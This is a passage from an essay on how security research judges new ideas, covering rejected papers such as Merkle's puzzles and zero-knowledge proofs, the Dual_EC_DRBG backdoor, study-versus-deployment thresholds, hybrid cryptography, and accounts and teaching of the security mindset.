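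The workshop can also risk accepting more unsound ideas in order to reject fewer good ones. Accepting an unsound idea mainly wastes an hour of discussion and one of a dozen places, because people are unlikely to deploy a system based on a workshop paper presented as unfinished. The workshop also suits work that has no system to test, such as Arne Padmos's criticism of the idea of a security mindset.

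It is unclear whether the workshop's papers influenced later research or practice. Bishop and colleagues quote the workshop's own description of its discussions as "an excellent medium" for developing ideas, but no study appears to have tracked what became of the papers. A few successes would not show that the workshop helped, since the large conferences have also published unusual ideas, and some papers that committees rejected became famous anyway. A useful study would compare the workshop's papers with similar ones that went elsewhere.

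The workshop's organisers note in their 2026 call that past papers often proposed new paradigms without implementing them, and they invite researchers to build on those proposals. Anyone can take up an old paper, and the original authors get a chance to comment if they are not involved. These attempts could provide some of the missing evidence, particularly if the workshop also publishes the ones that fail.

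## The costs of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting an idea

Most of what we know about wrongly rejected ideas comes from a few that later became famous, whose authors kept the rejection letters or remembered the refusals.

### Merkle's puzzles

In the autumn of 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, took a computer security course from Lance Hoffman, who asked each student for two project proposals. One of Merkle's was about data compression. In the other, *Project Proposal*, he asked how two sites could communicate securely when an enemy hears everything on the line and already knows everything either site knew beforehand. His first method was for both sites to guess keywords, exchange scrambled versions, and use any guess that matched. "No, I am not joking", he added. Hoffman preferred data compression. Merkle recalls on his website that he shortened and simplified the proposal,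 found Hoffman still uninterested, and dropped the course to keep working on the idea.

Merkle (2002), in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, reprints the drafts in which he developed a better method. With a million puzzles, it works like this:

1. Alice writes a million notes. Each contains a random serial number, a secret key, and a fixed word that is the same in every note. She encrypts each note weakly, so that there are only a million possible ways to unlock it, and sends them all to Bob.
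2. Bob picks one note at random and tries the possibilities until the fixed word appears.
3. Bob sends the serial number back openly. Alice looks up the secret key that goes with it, and they now share that key.
4. An eavesdropper sees the serial number but doesn't know which note contains it. She has to unlock one note after another, which may take a million times a million tries.

With N puzzles, Alice and Bob each do about N steps of work, and the eavesdropper does about N².

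Bob Fabry, a Berkeley faculty member, told Merkle to publish the idea and "win fame and fortune". Merkle sent it to *Communications of the ACM* in August 1975. The editor, Susan Graham, rejected it in October on the advice of an anonymous expert. The expert wrote that the paper was outside the mainstream of cryptographic thinking, that it did not define its puzzles, and that experience showed it was extremely dangerous to send key information in the clear. Graham (1975) added that the paper had no references. She asked whether anyone else had investigated the approach and, if they had rejected it, why.

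The expert's warning about keys was good advice for the systems people then used. But Merkle claimed to have found an exception, and the expert applied the rule without examining the claim. Graham's request for references was ordinary, and Schneier would later tell amateurs to credit earlier work, but Merkle had no earlier work to cite. Merkle recalls in *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, his slides for a later talk, that in 1974 the problem had no terminology and that talking about it only confused people.

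Graham also raised a better objection, that N² steps might not deter an eavesdropper who could set N codebreakers to work at once. If every computer makes a million tries a second, Alice and Bob need about a second each. One eavesdropping computer needs up to eleven and a half days, but a thousand of them need at most 17 minutes. Better puzzles can't fix this. *A Matter of Agreement* (2016) notes that Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody-Ghidary showed in 2008 that N² is the best any such scheme can achieve in the random oracle model. Graham had found a real limit of Merkle's method, but it was a poor reason to give up on the problem. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published another way to agree on a key, which as far as anyone knows gives Alice and Bob a much larger advantage over an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer.

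Merkle's drafts did well on the requirements that help an expert judge whether an idea is right. He stated what the eavesdropper knew and could do, and claimed a definite amount of work that a referee could have checked with simple arithmetic. The drafts were weak on references, and Merkle was unknown.

One later referee found the paper incomprehensible, and the last called the idea simple and wanted the paper much shorter. By then Merkle had expanded it from five pages to 43 to try to make it clear. He thinks the last referee understood it only because Diffie and Hellman had made the idea familiar. The paper appeared in April 1978.

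The delay probably hurt Merkle more than it hurt the field. Diffie and Hellman's paper came out about a year after Graham's first letter, so accepting Merkle's paper immediately would have brought the idea forward by about a year. Even that gain is uncertain, because an earlier paper by Diffie and Hellman on the same subject had, in Merkle's words, done "a belly flop". Merkle also lengthened his own wait by refusing to try another journal, because he would have lost the 1975 submission date.

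### The first zero-knowledge paper

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had more trouble with the first paper on zero-knowledge proofs, which Charles Rackoff later joined them in writing. Goldwasser said in an oral history for ACM, the computing society, that it "was rejected like 6-7 times". In a note printed in Crépeau's *Guest Editor's Introduction* (1996), Micali said that all conferences had systematically rejected zero-knowledge proofs.

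The idea is strange enough that a referee might well have struggled with it. Suppose Peggy wants to convince Victor that she knows a number w whose square is y, without revealing w. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number n. Square roots are hard to find in this arithmetic because the prime factors of n are secret.

1. Peggy picks a random number r and sends Victor r².
2. Victor tosses a coin and asks either for r or for r × w.
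3. He squares her answer and checks that it equals r² in the first case, or r² × y in the second.

Anyone who could answer both questions could divide one answer by the other and get w. An impostor can therefore prepare for only one of them, and has about a one in a million chance of passing all 20 rounds. Victor learns nothing about w, because he could have written an equally convincing record by himself. He would choose the result of the coin toss first, pick an answer at random, and work backwards to Peggy's opening message. Under the definition Goldwasser describes, a conversation reveals nothing if the listener could have simulated it alone.

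A referee in the early 1980s had to accept both a new kind of proof and a new definition of learning nothing, with little practical reason to do so. Goldwasser says she and her coauthors had no real application in mind beyond playing poker at a distance. Goldreich (2019), in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book*, attributes three years of incomprehension to how revolutionary the ideas were, not to how they were presented. A leading theory conference accepted the paper in 1985 but put it in a session on formal verification, which Goldreich takes as a sign that even this committee had misunderstood it.

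Goldwasser, Micali and Goldreich were all close to the work, and none of them quotes a referee's report, so we can't tell how good the reasons for rejection were. Luck may also have contributed. If a middling paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, as assumed earlier, it would be rejected six times in a row about a quarter of the time. The paper also improved between submissions. Goldwasser recalls that an early version relied on a computational assumption that she and her coauthors later removed.

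Publication had quick results. Goldwasser says that as soon as the paper came out, Adi Shamir pointed out that its ideas could be used to prove one's identity. Micali, Goldreich and Avi Wigderson soon proved the result about hard problems that Goldreich later used to defend security proofs. Some of this work might have started up to three years earlier, though referees were not responsible for all of the delay. Micali, Rackoff and Michael Fischer had a related paper accepted for a 1984 conference in Paris, where Micali presented it, but the three could not agree on how to write it up and it stayed out of print for twelve years.

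### Couveignes's forgotten note

In 1997 the mathematician Jean-Marc Couveignes wrote a note on a new foundation for key agreement, and the Crypto 97 conference rejected it. Couveignes (2006) explains in *Hard Homogeneous Spaces* that he then forgot the note until colleagues told him it might interest other researchers. He put it online nine years after writing it, with its original misprints.

Couveignes's idea generalises Diffie and Hellman's method. *Hard homogeneous spaces* defines a set of positions and a set of moves. Exactly one move leads from any position to any other, and the order of moves doesn't matter. On a clock face, for example, the positions are the twelve hours and the moves are rotations. Alice and Bob start at the same hour, and each makes a secret rotation and announces where it led. Each then applies their own rotation to the other's result, and both reach the same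 hour. A clock would be useless for this in practice, because anyone can work out a rotation from its start and finish. The space is "hard" if making a move is easy but working out which move somebody made is infeasible. Couveignes proposed using elliptic curves as the positions and isogenies as the moves.

The delay may have deprived researchers of nine years to study the idea, though they might not have used that time. Diffie and Hellman's method already did the same job much faster in 1997, and few people were looking for replacements that could withstand a quantum computer. Alexander Rostovtsev and Anton Stolbunov independently proposed a similar scheme in 2006. In 2018 Wouter Castryck, Chloe Martindale and three colleagues published a much faster version called CSIDH, which doesn't reveal the extra points that attackers later used to recover SIKE's secret keys. Couveignes does not report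 why the committee rejected his note, and he admits he was not quite happy with how he had written it.

### What the famous cases leave out

We can't estimate from such stories how often reviewers reject sound ideas, because a sound idea that nobody revived leaves no record. Bad ideas that reviewers rightly rejected usually leave no record either. Goldreich writes that sceptics doubted several ideas that Goldwasser and Micali introduced, and were wrong every time. That may be true, but he was writing in a book that celebrates their prize-winning work, and reviewers would look much wiser in a book about abandoned papers.

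The stories may also make false rejection look less harmful than it is, because somebody always rescued the idea. Diffie and Hellman were already working on Merkle's problem, and Couveignes had colleagues who knew of his note. False rejection would do the most harm when nobody rescued the idea.

An author's confidence does not help identify which rejected ideas are good. Goldwasser laughs as she recalls that she and her co-authors felt everyone else was an idiot, and Merkle took his first rejection as evidence that he had found something new. The amateur who kept repairing his broken cipher probably felt much the same. Electronic publication gives authors some protection against rejection, whether they are right or wrong. In a 1995 interview, Merkle praised the Web because journals could no longer keep a rejected paper from a wider audience.

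### A false acceptance: Dual_EC_DRBG

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. Programs use such numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, had promoted one of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method uses two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The standard lists both points with no explanation of where they came from. Multiplying a point by a number means adding together that many copies of it. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ.

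1. The generator holds a secret number s. It calculates the point sQ and releases most of that point's first coordinate, leaving out 16 of 256 bits on the smallest curve.
2. It also calculates sP, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number.
3. The attacker sees the output and tries all 65,536 values of the missing bits, which gives him a short list of candidates for sQ.
4. He multiplies each candidate by d. For the right one he gets d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and so the next secret number. He checks it against the generator's next output, and from then on he can predict everything.

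Finding d from P and Q is believed to be infeasible, but it is easy to choose d first and calculate one point from the other. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether somebody knows d.

There were warnings before the standard appeared. In emails from 2004 that later became public, John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q had come from. A contractor replied that Q was in essence a public key, and that he could not publicly discuss generating it openly instead. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom described the trapdoor in a 2005 patent application. Early in 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that even someone without d could distinguish the output from random numbers. The method was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives, so there was little reason to use it.

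In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack in a short talk at the Crypto conference. They had tested it with points they generated themselves, and they said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Schneier publicised their result that November and advised people not to use the method. NIST kept the method in the standard. Users could generate their own points, but a product that needed government certification had to use the ones printed in the standard.

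In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It dropped the method from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final revision in June 2015. By then the method had been in use for about a decade. RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used programming toolkit in 2004, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. RSA Security denied knowingly weakening its products.

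Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much traffic anyone read this way. The clearest damage came when somebody else used the design. In December 2015 Juniper Networks reported finding unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q, and that an intruder had replaced that Q with a different one in 2012. If the intruder knew the d matching the new Q, they could decrypt the private connections that passed through the firewalls.

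NIST advised people to stop using the generator six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning, although the warning was correct and easy to check. Critics could not show that anyone had d, and NIST in effect waited until they could. Under the presumption of insecurity, the designers would have had to give good reason to believe that nobody had d, for example by deriving Q from a public hash function. Michael Wertheimer, a former research director of the NSA, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers discovered the possible trapdoor.

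### When to study and when to deploy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound new design brings its users a benefit of 1, and a broken one costs them 50. If p is the chance that somebody breaks it, they should deploy it only when

1 − p > 50p, and so p < 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

Now suppose that studying a design costs 1 and that finding a sound one is worth 500, since many people may use it for decades. These units are separate from the earlier ones. If q is the chance that the design is sound, experts should study it when

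500q > 1, and so q > 0.2 per cent.

So an idea with a one in a hundred chance of being sound is well worth studying, but deploying it would be reckless. The thresholds for study and deployment depend on the invented losses, but they will be far apart whenever a failed study wastes only time and a failed deployment exposes people's secrets.

The same reasoning affects how strict reviewers should be. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and each reviewer passes 80 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. The table below shows the results of different rules if the reviewers' judgements are independent. The last column is calculated from the invented values above, leaving out the cost of the reviews and assuming that study always identifies the sound designs.

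| Proposals that go on to study | Sound | Unsound | Net value of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 | 990 | 4,000 |
| Those that at least one of two reviewers passes | 9.6 | 96.5 | about 4,694 |
| Those that a single reviewer passes | 8 | 49.5 | about 3,943 |
| Those that both of two reviewers pass | 6.4 | 2.5 | about 3,191 |

Requiring a second reviewer's approval removes most of the unsound proposals, but it also removes about one and a half sound ones. This is the worst rule in the table for choosing what to study, and even studying everything would be better if there were enough experts. The best rule is to let either reviewer send a proposal forward. That would also help an idea like Merkle's, which one competent reader recognised at once and others dismissed.

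Even the strict rule is too lenient for deployment, because more than a quarter of the roughly nine proposals that both reviewers pass are unsound. Requiring a third independent approval would reduce the unsound share to about 2.4 per cent, still slightly above the 2 per cent limit, and would leave only about five of the ten sound designs. Real reviewers are also not independent. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the second might pass half of the unsound proposals that the first passed, and about 25 would remain instead of two or three. More approvals of the same kind are therefore a poor substitute for years of attack by people with different training.

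Security communities should decide whether an idea may be studied separately from whether it may be deployed. A journal that published Merkle's puzzles in 1975 would have risked some readers' time, and one interested reader should have been enough to justify that. NIST needed much stronger evidence before it told programmers they could use Dual_EC_DRBG. The same standard included three better options, but that did not lower the risk for those who used Dual_EC_DRBG.

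People do not always respect the distinction. A company can advertise a published paper as if it were proof of safety, as Schneier's client could with his written analysis. Reviewers can limit this by stating which decision they have made and what evidence is missing, but they cannot always prevent it, so allowing study carries some risk of false acceptance.

### Running an old scheme and a new one together

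Users can sometimes deploy a new scheme before they fully trust it if they run it alongside an old one. In this hybrid deployment, two computers agree on one key with the old scheme and another with the new, then hash the two together to make the key they use. An attacker who breaks only one scheme still lacks one of the two keys needed to compute it. For signatures, the sender signs with both schemes, and the receiver accepts the message only if both signatures are valid.

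Google's Chrome browser combines Kyber in this way with X25519, an elliptic-curve version of Diffie and Hellman's method. Google and Cloudflare also combined SIKE with X25519 in a 2019 trial, so the 2022 break of SIKE would not by itself let anyone read that trial's traffic.

A hybrid changes the calculation because a break in the new scheme no longer costs 50. While the old scheme holds, users lose only the extra computing and bandwidth, such as the 1,184 bytes of a Kyber public key at the size Chrome uses, compared with 32 for X25519. If that overhead costs 0.1, again an invented number, deployment is worthwhile when

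1 − p > 0.1, and so p < 90 per cent.

Users can therefore accept a much less certain design, but only if they add it to the old scheme. They would need to meet the 2 per cent limit to switch off the old scheme later.

A hybrid's protection depends on its two schemes failing independently, as with combined software defences. But both schemes normally take their secret numbers from the same generator. If that generator were Dual_EC_DRBG, anyone who knew d might recover both keys. A mistake in the extra code could also expose the old key along with the new one. Finally, a hybrid needs an old scheme that already does the job, so it cannot help with a proposal for an unsolved problem.

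## What the security mindset is, and whether it is one thing

Proofs, contests, committees and hybrid deployments all depend on people who notice flaws. If the security mindset that these people have is one rare trait, a community has to find assessors who already have it. If it is several more ordinary skills, the community could teach each skill separately or look for them across a team.

### Seeing how things could be made to fail

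In his 2008 essay, Schneier contrasted the security mindset with good engineering, which is about making things work. He wrote that good security professionals can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. Besides the ant farm, he gave the example of SmartWater, a liquid with a code unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

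Schneier distinguishes this habit from domain expertise, which is knowledge of a particular subject such as cryptography or safecracking, and believes that expertise is far easier to teach. He gives the example of a student who collected her car after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. She wondered whether anyone who knew a customer's name could take the car, whereas most customers would have been pleased that it was so easy. She went on to discuss how a thief might do it and whether the dealer's lax security made sense. Schneier had questions about her analysis, such as whether the dealer's insurance would cover the loss, but he considered those matters of expertise. He cared more that she had noticed the problem and questioned it.

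Schneier presents his view of teaching as speculation. He also says that anyone can exercise the mindset by asking how they would get past a security device, or how they could follow the letter of a law but avoid its spirit. Both claims can be true if people can easily look for flaws when prompted but rarely do so otherwise. In that case, a reviewer may need less of the mindset than a designer does, because reviewers are asked to look for flaws.

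### Harmless failures

Later that month, computer scientist Ed Felten added to this account in Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. He noted that even Schneier doesn't name any terrible result of mailing ants to a stranger. It bothers a security professional that an outsider can make the system do something odd, even if no one can name a resulting harm. Felten calls such cases harmless failures, and says a clever opponent can combine them into something dangerous surprisingly often.

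His example is companies that sent automatic emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They presumably assumed that any replies would do no harm. Then a man registered the domain and began to receive the replies. These included bounced emails, some with copies of the original messages, which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

The companies could have avoided this by thinking carefully about what might be sent to the address and realising that some of it was sensitive. They could also have decided that directing mail to somebody else's domain was a bad idea, without working out what might go wrong. Felten writes that careful thought protects you if you're clever, while avoiding the odd practice "always protects you". He prefers not to rely on cleverness, because some opponent will surely be cleverer.

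"Always" is too strong, since precautions take effort and a large program has endless oddities, as the curl team found. Felten's rule is also open to Herley's complaint that no observation can justify dropping a precaution. The rule works best when the precaution takes little effort, as it did here. One of Felten's readers was surprised that so few people knew of RFC 2606, a technical document that reserves certain domain names so that nobody can register them. A programmer who had read it could have used one of those names without any special insight, so expertise can sometimes substitute for the mindset.

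Another reader objected that all this is just good engineering. He wrote that anyone who builds systems that do many things at once knows that chance is harder to guard against than any human opponent. A further comment gives an example of the difference an opponent makes. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a long random string, which works only if the string doesn't also appear inside the attachment. If the string is truly random, this is a safe assumption. If the string is instead made from the machine's identity number, the time and a counter, it will still almost never appear by accident, but someone who knows those three things can predict it and put it inside an attachment deliberately.

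An engineer who guarded only against accidents would have no reason to fix this. The objector said that he models failures as if they were deliberate attacks even when there is no attacker. If so, he would probably find the fault, but he is already doing what Felten recommends, and the disagreement is mostly about whether security people deserve the credit.

### Ordinary paranoia and a deeper skill

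The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, divides the mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each of them. The deeper skill is to treat a system's security as resting on an argument for why it is safe, and to remove assumptions from that argument. He says the distinction is his own but believes security professionals already mean both things by "security mindset". He counts Schneier's ants as ordinary paranoia and Felten's advice about donotreply.com as the deeper skill.

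He illustrates the distinction with a computer that has to check its users' passwords:

1. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an attacker reading the password file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. The system is now safe only if nobody can read that part.
2. The programmer encrypts the file as well. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must also be stored somewhere, and the attacker may steal both.
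3. The programmer encrypts the key, hides the second key elsewhere, and continues until there are seven keys. An attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly can probably read all seven, and each new piece of code may contain the bug that lets them do it.
4. A programmer with the deeper skill asks why the computer needs to store passwords at all. It can store a hash of each one, then hash whatever the user types and compare the two. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so an attacker who reads the file still doesn't have a password that the system will accept.

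The seven keys have the same problem as several software defences with a shared weakness. Hashing is better because the system's safety no longer depends mainly on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky would still protect the file, in case someone breaks the hash function. He would also add a "salt", a random string that the computer hashes with each password, so that a thief can't test one guess against every account at once.

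To practise the deeper skill, he suggests writing down the argument for a system's safety as plain facts, without words like "enough" or "too hard" that conceal a hope. "The password is too hard to guess" might become two statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning that it is as unpredictable as a random choice from 2^50 possibilities, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses needs support too. Yudkowsky supposes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. This allows at most about

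300,000 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10^11 guesses,

which gives the attacker less than one chance in a thousand of finding a particular password.

The arithmetic is right, but the limits apply only to guesses made through the login system. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on another machine. At 10^12 guesses a second, trying all 2^50 possibilities would take about 19 minutes. The list therefore depends on nobody reading the file, which is the assumption that hashing was supposed to remove. A reader of the dialogue who had worked as a security consultant pointed out the danger of this offline guessing, and thought that anyone with a password below 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. Programmers can make the thief's work harder by choosing a deliberately slow hash function.

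The consultant also wanted to remove the assumption, which hashing leaves in place, that the website can safely receive the password. The user normally sends it to the site at every login, so a fault in the site's memory can expose it. Some methods let the browser prove that the user knows the password without sending it. By this standard, a programmer who only hashes passwords has removed only some of the assumptions, which suggests that the deeper skill comes in degrees.

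### Whether some people simply lack it

Yudkowsky describes a third group, "happy innocents", who lack even ordinary paranoia. Such a person might invent a cipher that XORs a message with a repeating password. An attacker can easily break this by XORing two stretches of the encrypted text that used the same part of the password, which cancels the password out. If asked what could go wrong, the inventor might answer that the cipher is so strong that anyone who loses the password will never recover the data.

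Yudkowsky has sometimes had the impression that certain people can't imagine wanting their own cipher to fail, and he suspects that many who can will never learn the deeper skill. He is less definite about this than his critics suggest. He says that talent benefits enormously from practice, and that some people may have the ability but be afraid to let go of their own point of view. He calls his exercise with the plain facts a wild guess at how to train the deeper skill.

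Yudkowsky's evidence is mainly his own experience, plus examples such as the rule that a password must include a capital letter, a number and a symbol. This rule allows "rA1nbow!" but not "correct horse battery staple", although a string of random words can be much harder to guess. Yudkowsky guesses that whoever popularised the rule thought differently from whoever first proposed measuring entropy. Another reader of the dialogue suggests instead that checking for symbols is much easier to program, and programmers want to finish the job. If so, we can infer little from the rule about how its inventor thinks.

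This reader believes that paranoia lies on a continuum. The reader took a computer security class where the exam scores had a single peak, and argued that there would have been two peaks if people either had the ability or lacked it. This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from one class that people had probably chosen to take. The exam may also have tested knowledge more than the mindset, because the class taught many specific technical flaws.

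Even if people did fall into two groups, their scores might not show it. When two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the combined scores have two peaks only if the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the mindset adds 10 marks out of 100, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15. The averages would have to differ by more than 30 marks to produce two peaks, so the scores of a class in which half the students had the mindset and half had none of it would have only one peak.

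The reader makes a better point about employers. One company the reader had worked for suffered a serious data breach and hired expensive consultants to examine its code, but did little to change its culture or procedures. Schneier blames weak voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols on the lack of a security mindset, but some of their designers may have seen the problems and not had the time or money to fix them.

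### What professionals say about themselves

*The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. It concludes that the mindset has three connected parts: monitoring for anomalies that might affect security, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter in a larger context.

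The student at the car dealership did all three. She noticed that the attendant had asked only for her name, worked out how a thief could use this, and considered whether the dealer's arrangement made sense despite the risk. Schneier treats that last step, evaluation, as domain expertise, while Schoenmakers and colleagues include it in the mindset itself. The difference matters when choosing assessors, because a team like curl's already receives plenty of reports of anomalies and mainly needs people who can tell which ones are important.

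According to the study, the three parts develop differently and have different effects on people's lives and work. Most participants spoke well of the mindset, but they also mentioned strain on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. Earlier writing had not discussed these problems. A habit that people can't switch off may well be tiring, although Schneier remarks cheerfully that security professionals "just can't help it."

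The interviews help describe the mindset, but they can't show that it makes anyone better at security work. All the participants already believed they had the mindset, and Schoenmakers and colleagues did not compare them with peers who didn't. The participants had also recognised themselves in a short description taken from earlier literature, so their accounts were likely to partly agree with that literature.

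A similar problem affects *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange*, which examined what software developers write about phishing (tricking people into giving away secrets) on two question-and-answer sites. It found that the developers questioned assumptions and thought adversarially, much as the interviewed professionals had, and concluded that developers already have the right mindset. But developers who choose to discuss phishing are probably more interested in security than most.

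*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* summarises a study that compared 12 measures of ability, personality and motivation with superiors' performance ratings of 139 people in cybersecurity jobs. Eagerness to learn had a correlation of 0.32 with the ratings, conscientiousness 0.30, problem-solving 0.29, skill at detecting errors 0.23 and emotional stability 0.17. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings (0.32² ≈ 0.10), and because the study tested 12 measures, the smallest could easily be due to chance.

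Technical knowledge was not significantly related to the ratings, which fits Schneier's belief that expertise isn't the main thing. But skill at detecting errors, the closest of the five to what he describes, was not the best predictor. The ratings are an imperfect measure, because a manager may think highly of someone who is reliable but seldom finds a flaw.

The same article mentions a study which found that military cybersecurity staff were more suspicious than other personnel, and that those who had served longer were more suspicious still. Perhaps the work teaches people to be suspicious, or perhaps less suspicious people leave and the work only appears to have this effect. Researchers would have to follow the same people over several years to find out which is true.

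### Several attitudes in place of one

Arne Padmos rejects the idea of a single security mindset. In a 2018 paper published through the New Security Paradigms Workshop, he argues that the security field has adopted the idea that one attitude lets people think like an attacker, despite little evidence. He instead proposes several attitudes and links them to the different roles people have while a system is developed and used.

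Successful attacks give his view some support. The pupil who broke the directory cipher needed only a fresh eye, while breaking SIKE took an obscure theorem and breaking OCB2 took patient rereading. One attitude may not explain all three discoveries, though three memorable cases are not a representative sample.

Research on teams also gives some support to Padmos's view. *Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites a finding that the best cybersecurity teams have members who specialise in particular roles. It also reports that teams did better at cybersecurity exercises if they included people with hostile personality traits, so a team may benefit from a few natural attackers without needing everyone to be one. Neither result proves Padmos right. Specialists may do well because they get more practice at one task, whatever their attitudes.

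Few people have tried to measure whether the security mindset is a single trait, so the lack of evidence for one is not evidence against it. Researchers could give the same people separate tests of spotting anomalies, inventing attacks and removing assumptions from a design, and see whether people who do well on one also do well on the others. The answer would affect how a program committee chooses its members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher in ten is good at inventing attacks and one in ten is good at removing assumptions. If both abilities come from the same trait, one in ten has both, but if they are unrelated, only one in a hundred does. In the second case, the committee should recruit some people with each ability instead of looking for people who have both.

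People also use the term for different things. Dutton (2017), in *Fostering a cyber security mindset*, wants ordinary users to consider security in their everyday choices, which doesn't require them to invent attacks. *Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* combines awareness of one's surroundings with analytical, creative and practical adversarial thinking, and proposes that schools introduce these through foreign-language lessons. Two courses that claim to teach the security mindset could therefore have almost nothing in common.

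### What the accounts predict about teaching

If Schneier is right, students should pick up facts and techniques quickly, but most will not start looking for flaws in things nobody has asked them to examine. To test this, a teacher would have to see what students notice without a prompt, preferably some time after the course ends. Felten doesn't discuss how to teach the mindset, but his advice suggests that people who are poor at inventing attacks could still learn to remove odd behaviour if they can recognise it.

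Yudkowsky's account predicts that many students will learn to invent and block attacks, but that far fewer will learn to find a design that doesn't need the assumption those attacks exploit. If most students could find such designs after moderate practice, that would be evidence against his account. The three parts that Schoenmakers and colleagues describe may each need different training, so a student could become much better at spotting anomalies but no better at judging which ones matter. If Padmos is right, a course designed for a particular role should prepare people for it better than a general course in thinking like an attacker.

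An exam that asks students to list attacks on a given system can't show which of these accounts is right, because students could get better at listing attacks under any of them.

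## Teaching the security mindset and measuring the result

A course in the security mindset may please its students, help them write better lists of threats, or help them find real flaws and build systems with fewer of them. Only the last of these protects anyone, but it is the hardest to measure, and most evaluations measure only student satisfaction or the quality of the lists.

It is also hard to say what such a course should teach. Education researchers usually call the teachable part of the mindset adversarial thinking, and define it as the ability to think like a hacker. Hamman and Hopkinson object in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* (2016) that this definition makes it hard to state what students should be able to do by the end. In the 2016 interview *Bruce Schneier*, Severance writes that nobody can teach the mindset directly, because no textbook has a section on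 its principles. Most teachers therefore set exercises and hope that the habit develops with practice.

Students already have views about security before they do any of these exercises. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, interviewed 20 computer science students at a British university, half of whom had taken a security course. The recruitment advertisements didn't mention security, so the sample was less likely to consist of enthusiasts. When the students wrote down words they associated with computer security, no word appeared on even half of the lists, and two students, neither of whom had taken a security course, could think of nothing. One student thought small precautions were enough because "we are just average people". The students' attitudes resembled those that earlier studies had found in professional developers, which suggests that programming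 experience does little to change them. The interviewers didn't ask what the security courses had covered, so the study can't show whether the courses helped.

### Reviewing everyday products

The student who wondered whether a thief could collect her car was in Tadayoshi Kohno's course at the University of Washington. Kohno asked his students to post security reviews of ordinary things on a class blog, and they wrote about pill dispensers, traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. In each review, the student describes what the product does, identifies what is worth protecting and who might attack it, suggests weaknesses and defences, and judges how much the risk matters. The exercise needs little equipment and gets students to look for flaws outside the classroom. Schneier praised it in his essay and gave examples of good reviews. Those examples show that some students could review security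 well, but not whether they learned to do so in the course.

*Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking* (Young and Krishnamurthi, 2021) gives a better idea of what beginners can do in a similar exercise. Young and Krishnamurthi added short readings and written questions to an introductory programming course at Brown University. Most of the students were in their first year and had little or no security education. The researchers read a sample of 163 answers by 105 students to seven assignments, and noted whether each answer described experiments that went beyond the instructions, considered other people's aims or possible misuse, or referred to earlier homework.

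| Subject of the assignment | Answers read | Extra experiments | Other people's aims, or misuse | Earlier homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking a plagiarism detector | 25 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommendations based on other users | 25 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| How websites handle names | 25 | 11 | 15 | 1 |
| Similar searches on YouTube | 24 | 11 | 19 | 1 |
| Default settings | 20 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Abuse of the class discussion forum | 24 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
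| What user profiles leave out | 20 | 2 | 15 | 2 |

Nearly all the students could think of a way to abuse the discussion forum. For example, one noticed that the forum put a yellow star beside the names of staff, and that a student could imitate this by adding a star emoji to his surname. Students who couldn't yet build a forum could still find a weakness in one, so teachers don't need to wait until students have advanced technical knowledge to teach the security mindset.

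Students were much more likely to run extra experiments when the assignment asked them to try out a system. In the three assignments that did so (the plagiarism detector, names and YouTube), 35 of 74 answers (47 per cent) described extra experiments, compared with 8 of 89 (9 per cent) in the other four. This fits the idea that people can look for flaws when prompted but rarely do so otherwise. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the forum assignment told students they need not test their ideas and must not try them on anyone without permission.

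The study had no control group and no test before the course, so the students might have answered just as well on their first day. The course's professor and one of its teaching assistants scored the answers, and they acknowledge that they may have been generous.

### Exams that students must cheat on

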